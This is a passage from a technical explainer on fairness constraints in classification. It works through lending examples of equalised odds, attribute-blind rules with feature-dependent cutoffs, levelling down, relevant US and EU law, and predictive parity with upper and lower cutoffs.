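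λ_F = −p_{1,0} and λ_T = p_{1,1}.

At these prices, group 1 contributes p_{1,1} to the Lagrangian whatever the lender does with it. The same cancellation happens for each individual. Accepting a person in group 1 with score η changes the Lagrangian in proportion to

1 − 2η + λ_T η/p_{1,1} + λ_F(1 − η)/p_{1,0} = 1 − 2η + η − (1 − η) = 0.

Accepting and rejecting are therefore tied for everyone in group 1, even if no two people in the group have the same score. A single multiplier could not produce a tie at every score. Under demographic parity, for example, it adds the same amount for everyone in the group, so it can cancel the loss at only one score. With two multipliers, the amount added can rise with the score at exactly the rate at which the loss falls.

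Group 0's part of the Lagrangian becomes

(p_{0,0} + p_{1,0})F_0 − (p_{0,1} + p_{1,1})T_0 + p_{0,1}.

These are the weights for the whole population, so the lender chooses group 0's cutoff as if everyone belonged to group 0. This can move the cutoff away from 1/2. If half of the population would repay but only 40% of group 0 would, the cutoff falls to 0.4. With more than two groups, the multipliers cancel the loss of every group whose point is strictly inside its region.

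In the example, all four fractions p_{a,y} are 1/4, so λ_F = −1/4 and λ_T = 1/4. Group 1 contributes 1/4 to the dual value and group 0 contributes (1/2)(1/2) − (1/2)(3/4) + 1/4 = 1/8. The total, 3/8, equals the risk of the fair lottery. By weak duality, no fair rule can therefore err less than 37.5% of the time.

The multipliers also show how much a tolerance lowers the risk. Zeng and colleagues define a tolerance δ for equalised odds by requiring both disparities to be at most δ in absolute value. In the example, the lender can then lower group 1's false positive rate and raise its true positive rate by δ each, which reduces the risk by δ/2 because each multiplier has size 1/4. A tolerance of five percentage points lowers the risk from 37.5% to 35%, but group 1's point, now at F = 0.45 and T = 0.80, is still inside its region. The lender can use a single cutoff for group 1 only once the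 tolerance reaches about 11 points, and at 13 points the constraint no longer has any effect.

The cancellation explains a result from Small and colleagues, who object that a fixed lottery ignores differences in score. A white applicant with a score of 25 has the same 50% chance as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times more likely to default, while an applicant with 24.5 has no chance. They also think it unfair that some black applicants have a 97.2% chance of a loan when no white applicant can have exactly that chance. They instead let the probability of acceptance rise smoothly from 0 to 1 between two new cutoffs. They tried four kinds of curve on the credit data, and no group's accuracy changed by more than 0.016 percentage points. This is expected, because accuracy depends only on the point (F, T) and the group's base rate. The lender can therefore favour higher scores within the lottery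 without losing accuracy.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, by Xian and Zhao (2024), handles the ties automatically. The algorithm adds a tiny random number to the risk of each decision, then solves a linear program for the multipliers. For group 1, the resulting rule compares the score plus a multiple of this noise with a cutoff. In the notation used here, the multiple is

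1/(2 − λ_T/p_{1,1} + λ_F/p_{1,0}).

As the multipliers approach the values that cancel group 1's loss, the denominator approaches zero and the noise grows until it is comparable in size to the score. Xian and Zhao observe that their method amplifies the noise for the group with the higher curve, which makes that group's score less informative and lowers its curve to meet the other group's.

### Can a deterministic rule satisfy equalised odds?

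If every decision about group 1 is a tie, the lender can replace the lottery with any fixed rule that has the same two error rates. One such rule accepts people with the highest and lowest scores and refuses those in the middle. It accepts the 29.2% of group 1's defaulters with the highest scores and the 20.8% with the lowest, so F = 1/2. The high-scoring range also contains 74.8% of the people who would repay, and the low-scoring range another 0.2%, so T = 3/4.

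This rule is deterministic, exactly fair and as accurate as the lottery, but no sensible lender would use it, because it gives loans to applicants with less than a 3.5% chance of repaying and refuses applicants with a 55% chance. So this example requires randomisation only if the decision must depend on score and group alone, and a higher score must never hurt an applicant. If applicants also differ in some irrelevant detail, the lender can use that detail instead of the lottery, as in the earlier cases.

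Tang and Zhang (2022) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Attainability and Optimality* that deterministic classifiers generally cannot satisfy equalised odds. Their theorem gives two conditions for a deterministic rule f. First, each decision must occur in every group, which excludes accepting everybody or nobody. Second, among people with a given label, the accepted feature values must have the same total probability in every group. They call the second condition very restrictive because it requires f to closely match the distribution of features.

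The second condition is equalised odds written out for a deterministic rule. An arbitrary f will almost always violate it, but the lender may be able to satisfy it by choosing f to suit the distribution. If the distribution has no atoms and the lender knows each applicant's group, Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that a deterministic rule can match any randomised one.

Tang and Zhang illustrate their claim with a population that does have atoms. It has one feature, X, which is either 0 or 1, so the only deterministic rules for each group are to accept everybody, nobody, those with X = 1 or those with X = 0.

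| Decision | Group 0: F, T | Group 1: F, T |
|---|---|---|
| Accept X = 1 | 40%, 60% | 70%, 20% |
| Accept X = 0 | 60%, 40% | 30%, 80% |

No point in the first column appears in the second, so a fair deterministic rule must accept everybody or nobody. Half of the population has a positive label, so either choice has a risk of 50%. A randomised rule can reduce the risk to 40%. It accepts people in group 0 if X = 1, and accepts people in group 1 with probability 0.28 if X = 1 and 0.68 if X = 0. Both groups then have F = 40% and T = 60%. Scores with ties create the same obstacle for deterministic rules.

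In their experiment on 500 simulated people from this population, a deterministic classifier was 55% accurate with a disparity of 0.34, and a randomised one was 54% accurate with a disparity of 0.03. The best fair randomised classifier is 60% accurate. The shortfall may be because the base model was logistic regression, which in its usual form cannot give higher scores to X = 1 in one group and to X = 0 in the other.

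As with tied scores, atoms cause little trouble when they are small. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) plots accuracy against the difference in selection rates for every deterministic rule on a finite dataset. The attainable points form a dense grid inside a polygon.

If everyone in one group has the same score, that group's region is just the diagonal, so no rule that satisfies equalised odds, randomised or not, can do better than chance. Restricting the form of the rule can make equalised odds impossible to satisfy. For continuous outcomes, Tang and Zhang prove that a linear prediction cannot satisfy equalised odds in a linear model of the data unless the noise terms are Gaussian. This result applies only to linear predictions.

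They also prove that if a yes-or-no classifier is informative in every group, some informative randomised rule is fair, because each group's parallelogram has some width around the diagonal and so the parallelograms overlap. Adjusting yes-or-no answers in this way never beats training a classifier on all the features under the constraint, because the answers discard information. They point out that this is consistent with the optimality theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which concerns adjustments to the true score.

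A lottery also stops being fair if applicants can repeat it until they win, as Tang and Zhang point out. In the example with two curves, an applicant from group 1 with a 37% chance on each attempt would have a 90% chance of success within five attempts. If everyone kept trying until they won, the lower cutoff would become the only one and the two groups' error rates would differ again.

Cutoffs are enough, without randomising, when all groups have the same ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching, and the curves can match even if the lender needs a different cutoff in each group to reach the same point. They use this case to show the limits of any test based only on scores, groups and outcomes, by comparing two populations that can have identical statistics. In one, the best score adds information about group membership, perhaps through the languages a person speaks at home,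 and fairness means removing that information, which removes profiling. In the other, the score is a person's wealth, which alone determines the chance of repayment, and fairness means setting a higher bar for the richer group, which resembles affirmative action. They therefore recommend equalised odds as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness.

### Levelling down and the reply from incentives

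In the example with two curves, equalised odds leaves all decisions for group 0 unchanged. In group 1, the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan falls from 84.3% to 75%, and the share of future defaulters who get one rises from 37% to 50%. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down", which means achieving equality by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

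Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white patients. The designers can first reclassify some borderline black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the only way to close the remaining gap is to reclassify some white patients as low-risk. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and doesn't help any black patients.

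Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute the problem to combining an equality constraint with the aim of maximum accuracy. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy, and this raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. They ran the introductory code for Fairlearn, a widely used software package, on the Adult dataset with slightly deeper decision trees. Whether they equalised acceptance rates, true positive rates or true negative rates, the package raised the rate of the group that had been behind and lowered the rate of the other. They acknowledge that such results do not show whether the reductions were necessary. In the example with two curves, the reductions were clearly unnecessary, since the lender could restore group 1's old cutoff without affecting group 0.

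Philosophers have long made a similar objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If a city abolished all its public housing, nobody would have more of it than anyone else, so someone who valued only equality would have to call this an improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few egalitarians hold this strict view, since most also care about how well off people are. They argue that fairness methods default to the strict view because they measure only gaps between groups, and they propose guaranteeing each group a minimum rate instead.

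Equalising a different quantity does not solve the problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) finds that criteria based on helping the worst-off or bringing people above a threshold can still level down if they require equality between groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, set at what the group would have without any fairness requirement. In the example, no rule could satisfy both requirements if accuracy were equalised, because group 1 would have to keep its error of 26.4% and group 0 cannot get below 37.5%. The lender would have to give up equality or adopt another objective, such as the lowest risk for the worst-off group.

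Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds improves the lender's incentives. An unconstrained lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small minority, since mistakes about a few people cost it little. Under equalised odds, the group with the lowest curve limits the lender's profit from everyone. By the derivation above, if group 0 is 5% of the population and has the same base rate as everyone else, reducing its error by one percentage point lowers the risk by a full point under equalised odds, but by only 0.05 points without the constraint. In the example with equal groups, predicting group 0 as well as group 1 would cut the risk by 11.1 points under equalised odds and by 5.6 points without it.

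For the same reason, a lender bound by equalised odds gains nothing by improving its predictions for group 1. The argument also assumes that the lender can find better data about group 0, and Hardt and colleagues give no evidence that lenders respond to equalised odds by doing so. Until lenders improve their predictions for group 0, creditworthy applicants in group 1 bear part of the harm.

Hardt and colleagues describe equalised odds as moving the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. This description is plausible for a bank that loses a fifth of its profit. In cancer screening, though, much of the burden would fall on patients whose cancer goes undetected. A hospital that can afford better data could also collect it without first making its predictions worse for anyone. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a model's decisions only when better features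 and more data are no longer an option.

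## Decisions made without knowing the group

The optimal rules so far have depended on each applicant's group. Many lenders cannot use such rules, because the law forbids it or because they do not know the group when they decide. Suppose a lender has group labels in its past data and may use them to design the rule, but the rule, f(x), depends on the features alone. Such a rule is called attribute-blind, or blind for short, while a rule that uses the group is called attribute-aware.

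Strong duality still holds for randomised rules, because the risk and the disparity remain linear in f, and averaging two blind rules or reversing one gives another blind rule. But the best rule no longer has a separate cutoff for each group.

### A cutoff that depends on the features

Let η(x) now be the probability of a positive label given the features alone. A blind rule treats everyone with features x alike, so a fraction P(A = 1|x) of the people it accepts there count towards group 1's acceptance rate, and the rest count towards group 0's. Under demographic parity, the weight is therefore

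w(x) = P(A = 1|x)/p_1 − P(A = 0|x)/p_0.

The lender minimises the Lagrangian by accepting people for whom 1 − 2η(x) + λw(x) is negative, which means accepting if

η(x) > 1/2 + (λ/2)[P(A = 1|x)/p_1 − P(A = 0|x)/p_0].

If the features reveal the group, one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. The cutoff is then 1/2 + λ/(2p_1) in group 1 and 1/2 − λ/(2p_0) in group 0, as when the lender knows the group. Otherwise the cutoff lies between these values. Xian and Zhao describe it as the average of the group cutoffs, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each group.

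Since p_0 + p_1 = 1, the weight simplifies to (P(A = 1|x) − p_1)/(p_0p_1). People whose features carry no information about their group therefore face the ordinary cutoff of 1/2. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) point out in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* that the average cutoff over the population is also 1/2.

The feature-dependent cutoff comes from Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*. They started from the observation that a disparity in acceptance rates measures how well one could guess people's groups from the decisions. If an observer guesses "group 1" for everyone accepted and "group 0" for everyone refused, the disparity equals 1 minus the sum of the observer's two error rates. The lender thus wants decisions that predict repayment well and group membership badly, and the Lagrangian is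 a difference between two risks. In their notation, the rule accepts if

η(x) − c − λ′(P(A = 1|x) − c̄) > 0,

where c and c̄ are the cost parameters of the two prediction problems. Setting c = 1/2, c̄ = p_1 and λ′ = λ/(2p_0p_1) gives the formula above.

Under equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the score instead of shifting the cutoff. The rule accepts if

η(x)(2 − λ[P(A = 1|x, Y = 1)/p_{1,1} − P(A = 0|x, Y = 1)/p_{0,1}]) > 1,

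so the lender needs to know how likely a person is to belong to each group if they would repay. Yang and colleagues extend these results to several sensitive attributes, where the cutoff depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each subgroup. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) develops the blind case first and derives the aware case from it.

### Three districts

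Suppose a lender knows only which of three equally populous districts an applicant lives in. The two groups are equal in size, but group 1 is concentrated in the North and group 0 in the South. The cutoff for district x is then 1/2 + λ(2P(A = 1|x) − 1).

| District | Share in group 1 | Score | Cutoff at λ = 1/2 | Decision without constraint | Decision under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
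| North | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | accept | accept |
| Centre | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | refuse | refuse |
| South | 20% | 0.30 | 0.20 | refuse | accept |

Without a constraint, the lender accepts only the North. Its error rate is 28.3%, and it accepts 53.3% of group 1 but 13.3% of group 0. The Centre contributes equally to both groups' rates, so demographic parity requires the lender to accept the same fraction of the North and the South. Accepting both districts is better than refusing both, because repaid loans in the North would outnumber defaults in the South. The lender then accepts two thirds of each group, and its error rate rises to 41.7%. This rule minimises the Lagrangian for any λ between 1/3 and 2/3, so the duality gap is zero and no randomised rule is needed.

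The result is strange, however. In both groups, people in the South with a 30% chance of repaying get loans, while people in the Centre with a 45% chance of repaying are refused.

An aware lender could achieve a much lower risk. Suppose that group doesn't help predict repayment once district is known. The best aware rule then has λ = 0.2 and cutoffs of 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0. It accepts everyone in the North, members of group 0 in the Centre, and one in eight members of group 0 in the South, chosen by lottery. Its risk is 31.3%. Demographic parity therefore raises risk by 3 percentage points if the lender may use the group and by 13.3 points if it may not.

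Menon and Williamson give a formula for the extra risk the constraint adds. When the optimal rule is deterministic, the extra risk is the average of |2η(x) − 1| over the whole population, with a value of zero for anyone whose decision the constraint doesn't change. In the example, the constraint changes decisions only for people in the South, so the extra risk is 1/3 × 0.4, or 13.3 percentage points. The extra risk is highest when the features that predict repayment also predict the group. If people with high scores are no more likely to belong to one group than the other, the unconstrained rule already has little disparity to correct.

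Menon and Williamson also turned the formula into a simple method. One model estimates the probability of repayment, another estimates the probability of belonging to group 1, and the lender combines the two estimates using a chosen λ. The lender can change λ without retraining either model. On a German credit dataset where the groups were people above and below age 25, the method was generally competitive with one that builds a fairness constraint into training, and it made fewer errors when the fairness requirement was strict.

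### Which decisions to reverse

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the unconstrained decisions and work out which ones to reverse. Reversing the decision for someone with features x raises the risk in proportion to |2η(x) − 1| and changes the disparity in proportion to |w(x)|. The best decisions to reverse are those that remove the most disparity for each unit of added risk. Chen and colleagues call this ratio the bias score. With disparity measured as group 1 minus group 0, it is

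b(x) = w(x)/(2η(x) − 1),

and the optimal rule reverses a decision when λb(x) > 1. (They subtract the groups in the opposite order, so their score has the opposite sign.) This is the feature-dependent cutoff written in another form. The bias scores of the North, Centre and South are 1.5, 0 and 3. As λ rises, the lender reverses its decision on the South at λ = 1/3 and on the North at λ = 2/3, and it never reverses its decision on the Centre.

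Demographic parity and equal opportunity each need only one bias score, so a lender can rank people by it and search for the best cutoff. Equalised odds has two bias scores, and the rule reverses a decision when their sum, weighted by two multipliers, exceeds 1, so no single ranking works for every tolerance. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions that were reversed at a tolerance of 15% returned to their original values at 1%.

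The experiments used three datasets and disparity targets of 10%, 5% and 1%, with results averaged over three runs. On Adult, with gender as the group, the method was more accurate at a given disparity than one that modifies training, and its disparity on the test data was below or close to the target. On COMPAS, with race as the group, it again did better than the method that modifies training, but it did worse than a group-aware method under demographic parity, and its disparity on the test data was well above the target.

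Chen and colleagues attribute the weak COMPAS results to the dataset's small size (5,278 people). They used 1,056 people to choose the stopping point. Their theory bounds the excess disparity by a constant times √(log N/N), where N is the number of people used for this step. For N = 1,056 the square root is about 0.08, so the bound does not guarantee reaching a 1% target.

On the third dataset, the CelebA face photographs, they tested six tasks under equalised odds. The table shows accuracy and then disparity for four of them. Disparity is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

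| Label and group | No constraint | Bias scores, 1% target | Method of Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive", by sex | 81.9%, 23.8% | 79.3%, 4.0% | 71.7%, 3.8% |
| "Attractive", by age | 82.0%, 24.7% | 76.9%, 2.0% | 71.4%, 3.4% |
| "Big nose", by sex | 84.1%, 44.9% | 83.2%, 1.7% | 78.2%, 0.5% |
| "Bags under eyes", by age | 85.6%, 13.7% | 83.6%, 1.8% | 81.7%, 1.6% |

The blind method keeps far more accuracy than the older method, which uses the group. But this is an easy test for a blind method, because a photograph of a face usually reveals the person's sex and approximate age. The three districts show how much worse a blind rule can do when the features are only a rough guide to the group.

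Poor estimates of group membership cause different problems depending on how the lender sets the multiplier. Chen and colleagues choose their stopping point using people whose groups they know, so bad estimates mainly reduce accuracy. Xian and Zhao set their multipliers on data without group labels, so bad estimates can leave a disparity. They show that the estimates can be wrong for individuals as long as they are right on average among the people the rule treats alike.

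### Turning a blind problem into an aware one

A lender might guess each applicant's group and apply the best aware rule to the guess. In the three districts, this means treating everyone in the North as group 1 and everyone in the South as group 0. The lender would accept all of the North and an eighth of the South, which lowers the disparity only from 0.40 to 0.35. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this kind of substitution generally fails to achieve demographic parity when the task is to predict a number, and that a prediction can be fair to the guessed groups but unfair to the real ones.

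Gaucher and colleagues found a reduction that does work for two groups. A person is "1-like" if their features are more common in group 1, so that w(x) > 0, and "0-like" if w(x) < 0. Since D(f) = E[f(X)w(X)], the disparity is zero exactly when the accepted 1-like and accepted 0-like people have equal total weight, where each person's weight is |w(x)|. The lender can therefore treat the 1-like and 0-like people as two artificial groups of equal size and solve an ordinary aware problem. The rule can use a person's artificial group because their features determine it.

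The weighting also changes each person's score, which becomes

1/2 + V(2η(x) − 1)/(2|w(x)|).

Here V is half the average of |w(X)|, a standard measure of how far apart the two groups' feature distributions are. The new score can be below 0 or above 1, so it is not a probability. People with w(x) = 0 belong to neither artificial group and get the usual cutoff of 1/2.

In the example, V = 0.4 and each artificial group consists of one district. The new scores are 0.633 for the North and 0.433 for the South. Demographic parity requires the same decision for both districts, and the average score is above 1/2, so the lender accepts both. The method relies on splitting the difference between two distributions into a positive and a negative part. Gaucher and colleagues left open how to extend it to more than two groups.

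Blindness also complicates decisions that use several cutoffs. Gaucher and colleagues prove that, with known groups and continuous scores, a lender can compute the best fair numerical prediction of repayment once and accept everyone above 1/2. For blind rules, Divol and Gaucher (2024) show in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that applying cutoffs to the best fair prediction is optimal at every cost of a bad loan only if the optimal decisions are nested, meaning that anyone the lender refuses when bad loans are cheap is also refused when they are costly. Nesting can fail, and a lender that becomes more cautious may then have to accept someone it previously refused.

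### When ties appear

A tie occurs only if a positive fraction of people have a score exactly equal to their cutoff. Exact demographic parity produced no ties in the three districts, but allowing a disparity of up to 0.1 produces one. The optimal multiplier is then 1/3, and the South's cutoff equals its score of 0.3. The best rule accepts three quarters of the South by lottery and has a risk of 38.3%. The best deterministic rule that uses only the district still has a risk of 41.7%.

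Ties can occur even when scores are continuous. Suppose the groups are of equal size and η(x) = P(A = 1|x), so each person's probability of repaying equals their probability of belonging to group 1. At λ = 1/2, each person's cutoff equals their score, so the whole population ties. Every blind rule that satisfies demographic parity then errs 50% of the time, including the rule that refuses everyone. Gaucher and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the score plus any relevant combination of the group probabilities has a continuous distribution.

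Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption about the bias scores. Their assumption excludes the earlier equalised odds example, in which the rule knows the group and the two multipliers cancel the loss for everyone in group 1.

### Is a blind rule less discriminatory?

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) argued that blind rules of this kind achieve equal acceptance rates by treating groups differently in a hidden way. They showed this theoretically for features that correlate with group membership, and illustrated the practical consequences with experiments on real datasets. This happens with the feature-dependent cutoff, which the lender raises or lowers for each applicant according to how much that person resembles a member of one group. Someone from the favoured group who does not resemble its other members gets no help, and someone from the other group who does resemble them benefits.

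In the South, a fifth of the people who get a loan because of the fairness constraint belong to group 1, whose acceptance rate was already higher. Members of group 0 in the Centre gain nothing, although they are more likely to repay than those in the South.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses an example from university admissions. To admit men and women at equal rates, a blind rule favours applicants from subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants from others, such as machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning is then disadvantaged by other women's choices. The paper adds that the rule changes applicants' incentives and may therefore reinforce the segregation that caused the disparity.

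Divol and Gaucher prove that reordering within groups also occurs more generally, when a numerical prediction must have the same distribution in both groups. If no features fully reveal the group and the unconstrained score η violates this requirement, every blind prediction that satisfies it changes the order of some people within a group.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a fair prediction f preserves the order in both groups. Then η is an increasing function of f within each group. Since a person with any given features could belong to either group, the same function must apply to both. Because f is fair, it has the same distribution in both groups, so η must as well, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem does not apply directly to a single yes-or-no decision, because accepting everybody is fair and reorders no one. Divol and Gaucher note that when the groups are known, a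 fair prediction can preserve the order within each group.

The case for blind rules is that they always give two people with identical features the same decision. The best aware rule for the three districts accepts a member of group 0 in the Centre but refuses a member of group 1 there who is equally likely to repay. The person refused would have got the loan if they had belonged to the other group, which cannot happen under a blind rule. A blind rule also works when applicants do not disclose their group, and it does not require the lender to classify them by race or sex.

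How much this is worth depends on how well the features predict the group. If they predict it perfectly, the blind rule makes the same decisions as the aware rule. If they carry no information about it, every blind rule satisfies demographic parity and the lender does not need to change anything. The reordering occurs between these extremes. There, Lipton and colleagues have the better argument when the aim is to help a particular group with the least loss of accuracy, because open cutoffs do this directly and anyone can see how large the adjustment is, although such cutoffs may still be unlawful.

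### What the law allows

Under US employment law, an employer may not adjust scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), added by Congress in 1991). For these tests and groups, the ban covers all the group-dependent cutoffs derived earlier, whichever fairness measure they satisfy. It also covers lotteries whose odds depend on the group, including those used for tied scores and equalised odds.

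The status of the blind rule is less certain. It does not use any applicant's race, but its designer sets the cutoff for each set of features according to the racial make-up of the people who share them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion test because of the race of those who passed. An applicant denied a job because of a feature-dependent cutoff could make a similar argument.

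The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race and sex. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally bars creditors from considering either in any aspect of a credit transaction. This would prevent a US lender from using the race-specific cutoffs and lotteries that Hardt and colleagues and Small and colleagues calculated from credit scores. Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking applicants for this information, with exceptions such as the monitoring of home loans. Many lenders would therefore lack the group labels they need to design even a blind rule.

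A lender or employer that uses one cutoff for everyone may instead face disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law, so an executive order cannot repeal it there, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But the order and the proposal weaken one of the main legal reasons to impose a fairness constraint, while the ban on different cutoffs remains.

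EU law regulates the data as well as the decision. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment systems. The provider may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data would be inadequate, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

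This exception fits the blind rule, since the lender needs group data to design the rule but not to apply it. The exception does not allow a lender to look up an applicant's ethnic origin and choose a cutoff based on it. Sex and age are not sensitive data under Article 9, but EU equal-treatment law restricts decisions based on them.

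## Equal precision among those accepted

A bank learns whether the people it accepts repay their loans, but not whether the people it refuses would have. So it can observe its precision, the share of accepted people who repay, but cannot directly observe its true positive rate. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives this as a reason to study predictive parity, which requires equal precision in all groups. Northpointe used predictive parity to defend COMPAS.

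Accurate scores do not guarantee equal precision. The earlier lender has two groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 0. If it uses a cutoff of 1/2 for everyone, 75% of the people it accepts in group 1 repay, but only 65% in group 0. The lender here may use each applicant's group in its decisions.

### Why the usual argument fails

The precision in group a is

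E[f(X,A)η_A(X) | A = a] / E[f(X,A) | A = a].

Precision is a ratio of two linear functions of f, but is not itself linear in f. Suppose one rule accepts everyone in group 1 and people above 0.4 in group 0, so its precision is 60% in both groups. A stricter rule has cutoffs of 0.5 in group 1 and 0.7 in group 0, and its precision is 75% in both. Both rules are fair, but if the lender tosses a coin to choose between them, precision is 65.8% in group 1 and 63% in group 0. The mixture is unfair because the stricter rule accepts more people in group 1, relative to the number the first rule accepts, than it does in group 0, and so counts for more in group 1's average.

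The fair rules therefore do not form a convex set, so the argument for a zero duality gap does not apply directly. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues does not apply directly either, because it gives a learning algorithm a fixed penalty for accepting each person. Under predictive parity, that penalty depends on who else the rule accepts.

### Fixing the precision first

The constraint becomes linear if the lender first chooses a common precision v. Multiplying out the denominator gives

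E[f(X,A)(η_A(X) − v) | A = a] = 0 for each group a.

For any v strictly inside each group's range of scores, strong duality holds for randomised rules as before. If v is outside a group's range, the only solution is to accept nobody in that group, and its precision is then undefined. The lender solves this problem for each v and keeps the best result.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, use ranges of precision instead of single values. They require the smallest precision to be at least τ times the largest, and split the possible values into at most ⌈τ/ε⌉ overlapping ranges. The constraints are linear within each range. The best solution across the ranges is at least as accurate as the best rule that fully meets the requirement, and it misses the requirement by at most ε. For τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, there are at most 80 problems to solve. Jiang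 and Dobriban likewise fix a central value and let each group's precision differ from it by up to half the tolerance.

### A lower cutoff or an upper one

With a multiplier λ_a on each group's constraint, the Lagrangian minimiser accepts a person in group a if 1 − 2η + (λ_a/p_a)(η − v) is negative, or equivalently if

(2 − λ_a/p_a)η > 1 − vλ_a/p_a.

If the coefficient of η is positive, the group gets an ordinary lower cutoff. If λ_a exceeds 2p_a, the coefficient is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and the group gets an upper cutoff, above which the lender refuses people. This happens at a lower multiplier for smaller groups.

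Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, found in 2022 a simple way to tell which case applies. Once every group has precision v, the risk is

R(f) = P(Y = 1) − (2v − 1)P(accept).

If v is above 1/2, the lender should therefore accept as many people as it can while keeping the average accepted score in each group at v. Suppose it starts by accepting the whole group. The average score is then the group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive label. If the base rate is below v, the lender has to raise the average, and it can do this with the fewest refusals by refusing the people with the lowest scores. If the base rate is above v, it has to lower the average, so it refuses the people with the highest scores.

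The search over v is harder. Each group's risk is lowest when v equals its unconstrained precision, and never falls as v moves away from that value. The best v therefore lies between the groups' unconstrained precisions, but there may be several local minima in that range. Suppose one group contains 85% of people and has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other group, 99% of people have a score of 0.9 and 1% have a score of 0. The lowest risk achievable at each v has a local minimum of 34.1% near v = 0.76, where the lender accepts only 6% of the second group, and another of 29.6% near v = 0.89, where it accepts all of that group. A search that starts at 0.75 and stops when the risk begins to rise would stop at the first minimum and miss the lower one.

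### Two worked examples

For the lender with two equal groups, the best common precision is 70%. The cutoffs are 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 0, and the risk is 30%. Demographic parity swaps these cutoffs between the groups and has the same risk. But predictive parity widens the gap in acceptance rates, from 62.5% versus 37.5% to 75% versus 25%.

Baumann and colleagues saw a similar effect in the COMPAS data. In one of their cases, releasing someone who reoffends is much worse than detaining someone who would not, and the best single cutoff is a risk of 0.15. To equalise precision, the court would lower the cutoff to 0.05 for non-white defendants, detaining almost all of them, and raise it to 0.27 for white defendants.

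An upper cutoff appears when a small group has high scores. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for 98% of people and from 0.6 to 1 for the other 2%. Without a constraint, precision is 75% in the large group and 80% in the small one.

For v between 0.6 and 0.8, the large group's cutoff is 2v − 1 and the lender accepts a fraction 2(1 − v) of it. The small group's base rate is 0.8, so it gets an upper cutoff of 2v − 0.6, and the lender accepts a fraction 5v − 3 of it. Since 50.6% of the whole population would repay, the risk is

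0.506 − (2v − 1)(1.90 − 1.86v).

This is lowest at v = 5.66/7.44, or about 0.761. For v above 0.8 both groups have lower cutoffs and the risk rises with v, so 0.761 is the best value overall.

| Rule | Large group: accept | Small group: accept | Precision | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | above 0.50 | everyone | 75%, 80% | 24.90% |
| Equal precision | above 0.52 | below 0.92 | 76.1% in both | 25.31% |
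| Equal precision, lower cutoffs only | above 0.60 | everyone | 80% in both | 25.88% |

The lender refuses a fifth of the small group, and the people it refuses have on average a 96% chance of repaying. The small group's multiplier is 0.105, well above 2p_a = 0.04, so the coefficient of its score is 2 − 5.24 = −3.24. The large group's multiplier is −0.176. At the best v, the multipliers weighted by the groups' acceptance rates sum to zero, because otherwise a small change in v would lower the risk.

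Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated population with 20,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, and base rates of 39% and 60%. Their bank earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a constraint it would lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.3. The best rule with equal precision lends to people above 0.37 in the large group and below 0.84 in the small one. When the groups are the same size, the upper cutoff disappears, and the best rule lends to people above 0.44 in the group with the lower base rate and above 0.08 in the other.

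Some algorithms cannot find such rules. Celis and colleagues describe the optimal rule as a cutoff on an adjusted score, and this score can fall as η rises. Jiang and Dobriban restate the rule as a cutoff on η itself in each group, which is not always correct. Their algorithm mixes only rules that accept people above a cutoff on η, so it cannot bring a group's precision below its base rate. If the example requires exactly equal precision, the best the algorithm could do is the last row of the table.

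### When ordinary cutoffs are enough

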